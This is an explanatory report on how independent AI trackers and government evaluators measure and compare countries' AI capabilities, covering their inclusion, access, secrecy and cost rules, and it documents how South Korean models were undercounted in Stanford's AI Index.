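# Gaps in independent AI tracking and how outsiders check national capability claims

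## What do independent trackers measure about a country's AI?

An AI tracker is a public record of AI models, kept by an organization other than the companies and labs that build them. Some trackers only list models, with facts such as who made them and when. Others test the models, or ask people to compare them, and publish a ranking. Most trackers measure individual models, so to get a national figure, someone has to sort the models by country and either count them or pick the best one.

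Researchers, lawmakers and journalists rely on these comparisons. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts models by country using one tracker's data. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a test of a Chinese model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government test, against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

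### Getting access to a model and scoring it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To run one, a tester needs access to the model. If the developer releases open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model on their own machines. With API access, outsiders don't get the parameters but send requests over the internet to a copy on the owner's or a host's computers, which the owner can change or withdraw. Other models are available only inside a chat product, or not at all. API access was the most common arrangement, accounting for 45 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

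Developers usually publish their own test results when they release a model. These self-reported scores may be accurate, but the developer chose which ones to publish. Public benchmark questions also circulate online, so a model may have been trained on the questions used to test it. Some testers therefore use a private test set, whose questions they keep secret.

### Four kinds of tracker

A catalogue lists models without necessarily testing them. The main example is the research institute Epoch AI's database, *Data on AI Models* (2025), which held 3,731 models in late November 2026. To be included, a model must have been trained and have reliable documentation, but Epoch AI does not have to run it. Each entry records the developer, its country, the release date, how the public can use the model and, if known, the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.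 Only 38% of entries have a compute figure. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the models as notable because they meet at least one criterion of importance, such as heavy citation or a very large number of users. A catalogue can include a model that no outsider has used, but an entry may contain nothing about how good the model is.

Test-based indexes combine many benchmark results into one number. The firm Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* (October 2026), version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Tests that the firm marks as private carry 60% of the weight. The tests are mainly in English, and the firm measures multilingual ability separately, so a model that a national developer built to excel in Korean or Arabic gets little or no credit in the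 index for that ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, works differently. Models have rarely all taken the same tests, and a plain average would reward a model for having taken the easy ones. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

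$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores move away from 50% as capability rises or falls. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model with capability 140 should score about 25% and one with capability 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores.

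The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales other models' ratings to those two. A model needs at least four usable benchmark scores to get a rating. Some scores come from developers' own reports, which Epoch acknowledges may be cherry-picked, so it tries to reduce the problem by including its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index overstates the AI capabilities of countries whose developers mostly release open-weight models.

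Votes are the third basis for a ranking. On the website Arena, a visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Only votes cast before the models' names appear count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a relative of the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. On November 22, 2026, the text ranking included 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up. On the usual Elo scale, a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of the votes between the two.

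Arena describes its text ranking as covering "everyday chat", which is different from what the ECI measures. In September 2026, OpenAI had six of the ten highest ECI ratings in Epoch AI's *Models*, including the top one. Two months later, Arena's top fifteen contained no OpenAI models, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was seventh. New releases by rivals explain some of this difference, and Arena may not have listed every OpenAI model. But Arena also ranks models by which answers people prefer, while the ECI is based on a set of hard tests. American companies lead both lists, so the top country is the same, but countries further down could rank differently.

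Government evaluators are the fourth kind of tracker. Among them, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has published the most direct comparisons between countries. Its mandate includes assessing American and adversary systems and the state of international competition, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name changed to CAISSI after a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Earlier evaluations carry the name CAISI.

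CAISI's outside test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, found a longer lag behind American models than DeepSeek's own scores implied. (The lag is the time one country's model takes to match another's.) By DeepSeek's numbers, the model was about as capable as American models from two months earlier. CAISI (2026) downloaded the weights, ran the model on chips it rented and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, to make sure it was running the model properly. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on that test and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, where the scores were 44% and 60%. It was also wider on the mostly secret puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where they were 46% and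 63%.

The comparison shows how much the choice of tests can change a result. It doesn't establish that DeepSeek had trained on the public questions, because PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 require different skills from a science quiz, and a model can do well on one test and poorly on another without having trained on the questions. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it had results, which removes one way of biasing the outcome.

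Outside trackers are not always disinterested, either. CAISI's mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The private trackers have financial ties to AI developers. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, as Epoch AI discloses, and Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks.

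### What it can mean for a country to be ahead

"National capability" has at least five meanings, and the trackers cover them unevenly.

Independent trackers most often measure a country's best released model. Leaderboards show this directly, and CAISI's chart of American and Chinese progress tracks the most capable publicly released model from each country. One company's model can therefore be enough to give a country a high standing. The result can also depend on the skill tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model from June 2026 matched an American one from December 2025 overall, but matched one from February 2026 in cyber tasks.

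Trackers also count the notable models each country produces. Using Epoch AI's data, Stanford HAI counts 50 for the United States in 2025, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI warns that the models are selected manually and the list is not a census.

Counting capable developers gives yet another result. One South Korean company, LG AI Research, produced four of the 2025 notable models. A country in that position has a respectable total but few other developers to rely on if that company falters.

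Computing power measures what a country could build or run more than what it has built. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It also counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The number of data centers is a weak proxy for computing power because a data center can hold a few hundred chips or a few hundred thousand.

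The last group is models that exist but that outsiders cannot use. Public rankings show almost nothing about them. Arena tests unreleased models under code names, but under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it sends the results privately to the developer. A catalogue can record that such a model exists if there is documentation of it.

Two invented countries show how easily the order flips. Suppose that a score above 130 on some index counts as good:

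| Measure | Northland | Southland | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model | 152 | 147 | Northland |
| Released models above 130 | 2 | 9 | Southland |
| Developers with a model above 130 | 1 | 5 | Southland |
| AI chips | 400,000 | 250,000 | Northland |
| Best unreleased model | 153 | 158 | Southland |

Newspapers in both countries could truthfully report that their own country leads. Neither story would include the last row of the table, because no outsider could fill it in.

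### How a model gets a nationality

All of these comparisons except the one based on chips need a rule for assigning models to countries. The AI Index credits a model to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, which Stanford HAI notes can lead to double-counting. For example, a paper with nineteen authors at a university in Beijing and one at a laboratory in Toronto would count as one full model for China and one for Canada. This rule helps countries whose researchers often join foreign projects. For a country with a total of only one or two models, a single co-author can double the count.

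The rule also requires a paper with authors. Industry now produces over 90% of notable models, and a company may announce a model without an author list. The model is then presumably assigned to the company's home country. Epoch AI's database defines its country field this way, as the country or countries associated with the developing organization, with a "Multinational" tag for organizations that belong to several. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which reuses Epoch's data, defines the country as the location of the primary organization with which the authors are affiliated. Read literally, that definition leaves out the secondary affiliations that the AI Index would count.

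Multinational firms fit none of these definitions well. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Stanford HAI includes its research under Google when counting by organization. Stanford HAI credits Google with 12 notable models for 2025 and Britain with one, so at most one of Google's models counted as British, regardless of where their developers worked. The same count lists Hong Kong separately from China, and adding the two would give 31 models only if no model appears under both.

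A country's models may also be built on foreign ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost, and open weights let a developer do this with a model from anywhere. Epoch AI's catalogue has a separate column for the base model, with an entry for 709 of the 3,731 models, but its country column describes the organization that did the later work. If a company in Seoul fine-tunes a Chinese model, the catalogue lists the result as South Korean, and anyone who counts only the country column misses the Chinese base model.

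## What does a model need in order to be listed and ranked?

To list or rank a new model, a tracker's staff first have to notice it and find reliable documents about it. To test it, they also need access to the model, some assurance that secret questions will stay secret, and enough money for the run. An index that combines many benchmarks needs results from several of them. A model can drop out at any of these stages for reasons that have little to do with how good it is.

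Suppose a state-backed company in Southland, an invented country, trains a language model for $3 million, announces it in the local language and offers it through a chat app that only residents can use. Most leaderboards would have no way to rank the model, even if it were excellent.

### Being noticed and documented

Epoch AI's catalogue is the easiest tracker to get into. Its *Inclusion* sets three rules: reliable documentation must show that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must include a component that learns, and someone must have trained it. The model doesn't need its own paper. Epoch accepts the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, because other sources confirm it existed. It rejects a theoretical work on similar systems because nobody trained a model for it.

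Southland's model meets all three rules, so it can be listed if Epoch hears about it. Epoch's staff look for models in news coverage, benchmark results, releases from the main laboratories, conference papers, literature reviews and older datasets, and they take suggestions from contributors. Epoch AI says it also runs an automated weekly search for new models through Google's Search API. These methods probably work best for models that get press coverage in a major language, and a release announced only on a Southland company's website would be easier to miss. Developers who know about the catalogue, or anyone else who does, can report a missing model by email.

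Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but warns that less prominent ones may take months. A country's total for a given year can therefore keep rising long after that year ends. Epoch considers its coverage most thorough for language and vision models developed since 2018 (1,801 and 536 models in June 2026) and probably worse for fields such as audio generation. If a developer releases one model in several sizes, Epoch prioritises the version that used the most training compute, so a family of six models may add only one entry.

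National counts usually rely on the smaller group of notable models. Epoch marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training compute cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognized benchmark
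- an equivalent level of historical significance
- notability at least as great as the other criteria imply, at the discretion of Epoch's staff

The cost criterion gets harder to meet as the leading developers spend more. Once the most expensive model costs over $100 million, the threshold is 1% of that model's cost instead of a fixed $1 million. Southland's $3 million model would qualify with the record at $200 million, but not if the record rose to $500 million, which would put the threshold at $5 million. A country's count of notable models could therefore fall even if its developers changed nothing.

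New models rarely have 5,000 citations, and in a country of five million people, a million monthly users would be a fifth of the population. State-of-the-art performance is therefore the most realistic way for many national models to qualify. Epoch asks whether a model was the best in existence at "a task of genuine interest", which could include a task in Southland's language. A benchmark counts as recognized if it has at least 100 citations, or at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or if it is a key result in a publication at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch can also accept other convincing evidence, such as a high-quality study of users' preferences. A country with an active research community can meet these conditions, but someone has to build and publish the benchmark first.

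Epoch's database overview still gives the older citation threshold of 1,000, while its detailed criteria give 5,000. Anyone comparing counts of notable models from different years needs to know which threshold applied.

### Letting outsiders use the model

A leaderboard can only rank a model that outsiders can use. Arena publishes detailed rules on access and tightened them during 2026. In April it accepted any model that was "generally available to the public". By October, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* restricted the ranking to "first-party foundation models" available to the global public.

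A model can meet the October rule in four ways. It can have open weights, a global public API with transparent pricing and documentation, or a place in a global consumer service, as OpenAI's models have in ChatGPT. The developer can also offer it first in Arena's own chat, with a public promise to release it generally within two weeks of the score. In that case, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena requires at least 30 days of access and removes models that become unavailable sooner.

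Southland's chat app doesn't qualify because only residents can use it. The company might have argued that it qualified under the April wording, which asked for a "widely accessible" service. The model could still qualify if the company published its weights. Arena doesn't define "first-party", which could be a problem for other national models. The term may only exclude companies that resell someone else's model under a new name, but a stricter reading would also exclude a model that a national developer made by fine-tuning foreign weights.

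When a company releases a model that Arena has already tested privately under a code name, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may test several variants before release, and critics have complained that this favors large laboratories. Arena replied in *Our response* that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity to test, and that it had tested nine for the Canadian company Cohere.

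Artificial Analysis (2026) gives no rule for choosing models in its announcement of Intelligence Index 5.0, but the results show that it will rank a model as open-weight before the weights are public. On October 27, 2026, it named Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the top open-weight model with a score of 46, and noted that Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Among models whose weights were already public, the best score was 32, shared by two other Chinese models. The best "open" score that day therefore differs by 14 points depending on whether a promised release counts.

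Even when a model is publicly available, testers may not get answers from the model they are paying for. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that checked each request for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Testers who used the API got a refusal unless they chose to send the request on to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Artificial Analysis accepted Opus 4.8's answers on roughly 8% of its index tasks at the time. Its score for Fable 5 therefore included answers from both models.

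Another testing firm, Vals AI, calculated scores both ways. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The first figure includes another model's answers and the second counts unanswered questions as wrong, so neither measures Fable 5's own ability in science.

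### Keeping the questions secret

When a tester uses a developer's API, the developer's computers receive every question in readable form. The company could store the questions, pay experts to answer them and train its next model on the results. It could also train on the questions by accident if it routinely trains on customers' requests. The tester cannot inspect the company's systems to check, and the company has a commercial interest in the score. An evaluator that has spent years writing secret questions may reasonably refuse to share them.

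If the developer sent its model to the evaluator instead, the questions would be safe, but the developer would have to trust the evaluator with its weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem. Most evaluators settle for a contract in which the company running the model promises zero data retention, meaning it will not store the questions or answers.

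The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, requires such an agreement from every company whose model it tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two secret sets of 120 tasks each in ARC-AGI-2. Of these, the foundation tests commercial models only on the "semi-private" set, which still carries some risk of leakage because the foundation sends it to outside APIs. It reserves the fully private set for its own competition. Each task is worth about 0.8 percentage points, so four leaked tasks could raise a score by more than three points.

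The foundation looks for signs of leakage by comparing scores on public and secret tasks. ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions require the two scores on ARC-AGI-2 to be within three percentage points of each other. A system that scored 60% on the public tasks and 40% on the secret ones would fail, because its makers had most likely tuned it to the public set. The permitted gap is wider for ARC-AGI-1 (ten points) and ARC-AGI-3 (fifteen), because their public and secret tasks differ in difficulty. If the secret tasks leaked, the gap would instead narrow over time. The foundation also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

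The foundation applied its rule to Fable 5. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so the foundation declined to run its verified tests. It said it would publish results if it could get them without handing over the questions. As a result, one of the strongest models in the world, from a company in the foundation's own country, had no verified score at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Fable 5 later got a score on ARC-AGI-3.

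Some tests withhold only the answers, which gives partial protection. Artificial Analysis counts these tests toward the private 60% of its index. A developer that stored the questions would still have to work out the answers, which is hard for research-level physics but easy for simple factual questions.

The contract may be an obstacle for a foreign developer. An American nonprofit would probably struggle to enforce a promise of zero data retention against a company in another legal system, and it may lack the personal contacts that ARC Prize says it builds with laboratories' researchers and leaders. Arena avoids the problem because its visitors write the questions, and it shares conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models.

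### Running open weights on someone else's servers

A model with open weights can be tested without going through its developer. A hosting company can download the weights, run the model on its own computers and sell access to it. The tester then sends its questions to the host, which didn't build the model and gains little from a high score. METR, a research organization that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, looks for such a host whenever it evaluates an open-weight model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the host must offer zero data retention for METR's private tasks and "stable, correct inference". ARC Prize also uses an outside host if it selects an open model whose developer has no API.

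The second of METR's conditions can be hard to meet. A host may store the parameters at lower numerical precision to save money, limit the length of answers, or format requests differently from the way the developer intended. Its servers may also fail during long tasks. Any of these can lower a model's score even when its weights are good. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the stages of a test at which such choices affect the result. The choice of API provider caused the widest swings, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

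In June 2025, METR tested six Chinese models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies. METR allowed each run of DeepSeek-R1 up to 8 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and each run of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B up to 2 million. It had trouble giving Qwen2.5-72B more because the API was unreliable, and it expected that only this model would have gained substantially from a larger allowance. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about five minutes, which means that it should succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert five minutes. A more reliable host might have produced a higher figure, but METR's results don't show how much higher.

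The ECI reduces the effect of bad hosts by taking each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings and providers, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch's data include results for Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, from the hosting companies Fireworks and Novita. Taking the best score only helps when someone has tested the model on more than one host, which is more likely for a famous model than for one from Southland. An evaluator with enough money can also run the weights itself, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

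### Paying for the run

Running Artificial Analysis's index once takes 6,252 attempts: 3,000 at factual questions, 1,000 at exam questions and 2,252 at longer tasks, many of which the firm repeats three or five times. For the ten highest-scoring models in October 2026, the average cost per task ranged from $0.96 to $13.04. Much of the difference comes from how long a model works on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, which cost $10.04. A tracker that could afford only the lowest setting would have ranked the leading model far down the list.

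To evaluate a model, METR mainly needs staff time. Staff choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and try it out on a small set of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR gives priority to evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI, and tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In spring 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all American, as recent models without an estimate. A model's absence from METR's chart is therefore weak evidence that the model is poor or that METR neglects its country.

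ARC Prize spends no more than $10,000 on a run. It doesn't average scores over several runs, but it often retests a model at different reasoning levels. It chooses which models to test at its own discretion, and its rules for commercial APIs require revenue of more than $10 million a month. The foundation argues that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build a model that works well in general, and has less reason to tune one to a benchmark. That may be true, but the rule excludes commercial services from young companies and small countries even if their developers are honest. A state-backed model with free access and no sales would presumably fail it too.

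Open-source developers can also submit a system to ARC Prize's community leaderboard, where the foundation does only a light review and may select the best entries for verification. To use this route, developers must publish everything needed to run the system, so downloadable weights alone aren't enough. The foundation refunds up to $2,500 of the costs of each new verified high score.

AI companies sometimes help cover the cost of testing their models. ARC Prize accepts free API use from the companies it tests, discloses it, and says donors have no influence over what it tests or publishes. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. All five are American or American-owned. Even if the gifts don't affect the results, they make these companies' models cheaper to test than those of a developer that gives nothing.

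### Collecting enough scores

Arena needs at least 1,000 votes on a model before it publishes a rating, and typically waits for more. The ECI has a stricter requirement than its simple minimum of four benchmarks suggests. Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, at least four of a model's scores must fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization. To normalize a score, Epoch moves the result of random guessing to zero and the highest possible result to one. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes

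$$\frac{0.40-0.25}{1-0.25}=0.20$$

A raw score of 30% becomes 0.07 and doesn't count toward the four.

Scores near zero or one say little about a model's capability, because the curve that Epoch fits is almost flat there. From the formula for expected scores, it is possible to work out which models a benchmark can help to qualify. The expected score lies between 0.1 and 0.9 when

$$|C_m-D_b|<\frac{\ln 9}{\alpha_b}\approx\frac{2.2}{\alpha_b}$$

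ARC-AGI should therefore give usable scores for models with a capability of about 135 to 156. WeirdML has a shallower slope, so its range is wider, at about 118 to 173. A modest national model with a capability of 125 could score close to zero on ten tests like ARC-AGI and still have no ECI. It would need results on easier tests, which few people run on new models.

Epoch also concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, its staff acknowledged that coverage of smaller models was "spottier". A country whose developers build small models for phones or local businesses will tend to have fewer rated models than one whose developers compete for the top score.

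The rule probably explains two gaps in the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. One version of the data, whose newest models date from December 2025, has no ECI for GLM-4.5 or GLM-4.6, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch knew about both models, since it had their release dates and compute estimates. It gives no reason for the gaps, but it tells developers whose models lack a rating that it is most likely still trying to obtain more scores. Several American models, including Grok 4 Fast and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also lack an ECI, as does the French model Magistral Small 1.1. Nothing in the data suggests that Epoch applied a different rule to Chinese models.

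Record-keeping may partly explain why GLM-4.5 has only four scores. The data contain a separate entry for a copy of the model on the hosting service Chutes, which lists no developer or country. If some of the model's results were filed under that entry, they may not have been counted among the four.

Even when a model is rated, the rating may be imprecise. In the same data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 145.3, with a plausible range from 139.8 to 153.2. The range for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was narrower, from 148.4 to 151.9. Qwen3-Max could therefore have been several points behind GPT-5.1 or slightly ahead of it.

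### The language of the tests

None of these trackers requires a model to speak English, but a model that doesn't will struggle to rank well on some of them. Artificial Analysis's index, for example, is mainly in English and excludes results from the firm's multilingual test, Global-MMLU-Lite. Epoch warns that highly specialized models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. This could apply to a model built mainly for speakers of one language.

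The ARC-AGI puzzles depend less on language. In the first two versions, the model receives colored grids and has to produce another grid, so the puzzles compare models trained on different languages more fairly. But they measure a much narrower skill than most people have in mind when they ask how good a country's AI is.

The rules below are the ones in force in the second half of 2026, except METR's, which date from the spring.

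| Tracker | Choice of models | Access needed | Secret questions | Cost or effort | Results needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: catalogue | Any trained, learning model with reliable documentation | None | None | No test to run | None |
| Epoch AI: ECI | Priority for possible frontier models | Enough for someone to test it | Depends on the benchmark | Combines Epoch's own tests with outside results | Four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
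| Artificial Analysis: index 5.0 | No rule in the announcement | Open weights not required | Private tests or held-out answers carry 60% of the weight | $0.96 to $13.04 per task for the top ten models | Nine tests, mainly in English |
| Arena | First-party models open to the global public | Weights, API, public service or early release, for at least 30 days | None, as visitors write the requests | Visitors supply the votes | At least 1,000 votes |
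| METR | Notable releases, as capacity allows | Must be public before METR publishes | Zero data retention for private tasks | At least one to two weeks | About 1,000 runs |
| ARC Prize: verified leaderboard | At its discretion; commercial APIs need over $10 million in monthly revenue | Public model, through another host if an open model's developer has no API | Zero data retention | Up to $10,000 per run | One run for each reasoning level tested |

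## Which countries' models have been left out, and how was it noticed?

South Korea is the best-documented case. Stanford HAI's AI Index undercounted its models in 2024 and again in 2026, and both times the country's science ministry asked Stanford for a correction. The published figures were:

| Edition | What it counted | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Foundation models from 2023 | 0 | 109 | 20 |
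| 2025 | Notable models from 2024 | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 2026, first version | Notable models from 2025 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 2026, revised version | Notable models from 2025 | 8 | 59 | 35 |

### A count of zero in 2024

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. The Asia Business Daily (2024) reported that the 2024 edition credited Britain with eight foundation models and the United Arab Emirates with four. The edition's separate list of notable models included two from Egypt and none from South Korea.

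Korean developers disputed the foundation-model figure within days. Ha Jung-woo, who led AI research at the internet company Naver, pointed out that Naver's HyperCLOVA had an API, dozens of related papers and nearly 100 citations. He said Korea's count was zero because Stanford HAI had switched to data from a paper by one of its own groups, and that the paper omitted many major models from around the world (Lee, 2024). Ha also thought China's total of 20 was suspiciously low. According to Lee, Stanford HAI had added a note that Korean and Chinese models might be missing, but a reader who saw only the national totals would not have known that.

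The science ministry took the complaint to Stanford through the South Korean consulate in San Francisco. The ministry named five model families that Korean companies had already built: Naver's HyperCLOVA X, LG's EXAONE, Samsung's Gauss, Konan Technology's Konan LLM and NCSoft's VARCO. ZDNet Korea reported this in an article on the repeated omissions (장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준*).

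These examples are good evidence that South Korea's count of zero foundation models was wrong. They don't establish the right number, because some of the five families may not have had a new release in 2023. If each family had contributed one model, South Korea would have ranked between Britain and the Emirates.

The count of zero notable models is harder to fault. A model must meet certain criteria to be notable, and HyperCLOVA had far fewer citations than even Epoch AI's older threshold of 1,000. It might have qualified through its number of users or its performance in Korean, but Ha's objection didn't address those criteria. Egypt's count of two may be partly due to the rule that one author at a local institution is enough to credit a country with a model.

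### From one model to eight

South Korea had one notable model in the 2025 edition, LG's EXAONE 3.5. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025) reports that Epoch AI, which supplied the data, had also recorded two of Naver's HyperCLOVA models as very large. Epoch therefore knew about Naver's work but had not marked any Naver model from 2024 as notable. LG AI Research publicized the listing in *LG's EXAONE 3.5 listed in "Notable AI Models* (2025), announcing that no other Korean model had joined Epoch's notable list since 2023.

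Stanford HAI released the 2026 edition on April 13, counting five Korean models. On April 14 the ministry publicized South Korea's third place behind the United States and China, according to DigitalToday (2026), and its deputy prime minister said that national support was showing results. Nine days later the ministry announced that Stanford had left models out and would raise the count to eight. 장 reports that ZDNet Korea had also asked Stanford to check.

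The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) lists the eight. A ZDNet Korea headline from the same day reported that the original five had come only from LG and Naver. Stanford HAI's first version credits LG with four models, which leaves one for Naver, so it is possible to work out which three were missing:

| Developer | Models in the corrected list | In the first version? |
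|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0 32B, EXAONE Path 2.0, EXAONE Deep 32B | Yes |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | Yes |
| Upstage | Solar Open 100B | No |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | No |
| NC AI | VAETKI | No |

The corrected version of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists eight South Korean models. It still lists four from LG, so the additions came from other companies. By June 8, the Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026) was using the new national totals in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*.

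On November 19, seven months after the ministry's announcement, EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) still gave the figure as five.

The news reports also show that foreign models can be hard to find by name. NC AI's model is 배키 in Korean. The Asia Business Daily's English version calls it BAEKI, and DigitalToday (2026) calls it VARCO, the name of the older NCSoft family that the ministry had listed in 2024. Someone who searched a catalogue for "VARCO" could find an entry and wrongly conclude that NC AI's new model was there. In 吳's article, LG's K-EXAONE appears as "K-Xavier".

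### Why three models were missing

Stanford HAI used a copy of Epoch AI's database from February 12, 2026 for its first version and one from April 22 for the revision. Several of the Korean models were among the last releases of 2025, so Epoch had only about six weeks to find them before the first copy was made. Epoch AI's *AI Models* gives two weeks as the normal time for adding even a major model.

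The best explanation for the omissions is that the models were released late and came from developers that Epoch knew less well. Lateness alone can't explain them, because K-EXAONE came out at about the same time as Solar Open and A.X K1, and Stanford HAI appears to have counted it from the start. Its developer, LG, already had a model on Epoch's notable list, so Epoch's staff had a reason to watch for the next one. Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI had no recent model on the list. Because of the February date, a delay of a few months led to an omission from an annual report.

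It's also possible that Epoch had found some of the missing models but had not yet assigned them to South Korea. Between the two versions, the number of notable models for 2025 rose by only seven, from 95 to 102. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and the Shanghai AI Lab together gained at least six. So at most one of the added models could be Korean, unless some of the others were joint projects or Epoch removed older entries.

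The national totals support this explanation. Across the countries and territories in Stanford HAI's chart, they rose by 18, from 89 to 107, although only seven models were added. One model can count for several countries, but a gap this large suggests that some models already in the data were assigned a first or second country. The country field might be more likely to be blank for a company that Epoch had not dealt with before. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, 98% of models in the whole database had a country listed in late November.

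Outsiders could settle the question by comparing saved copies of the database from February and April. A current copy isn't enough because, according to Epoch's guide to its fields, it gives each model's publication date but not when Epoch added the model or assigned its country.

장's article suggests another reason Korean models are easy to miss. Conglomerates, telecom firms, game companies, startups and research institutes all build them, and they differ in how they publish papers, offer APIs and report benchmark results. A foreign researcher who checks only a few large laboratories will overlook part of the country's work.

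### What the correction changed

South Korea stayed in third place. The United States gained nine notable models but went from having ten times as many as South Korea to about seven times as many. China gained five, and Singapore entered the chart with one. Stanford HAI had evidently refreshed the data for every country, so the revision also added models for countries that had not asked for changes.

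The new data also contradicts one of the report's findings. The revised edition's overview still includes the first version's sentence that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The first version's chart of how developers release their models supported this, with 95 for 2025 and 98 for 2024, but the revised chart has 102 for 2025 and still 98 for 2024.

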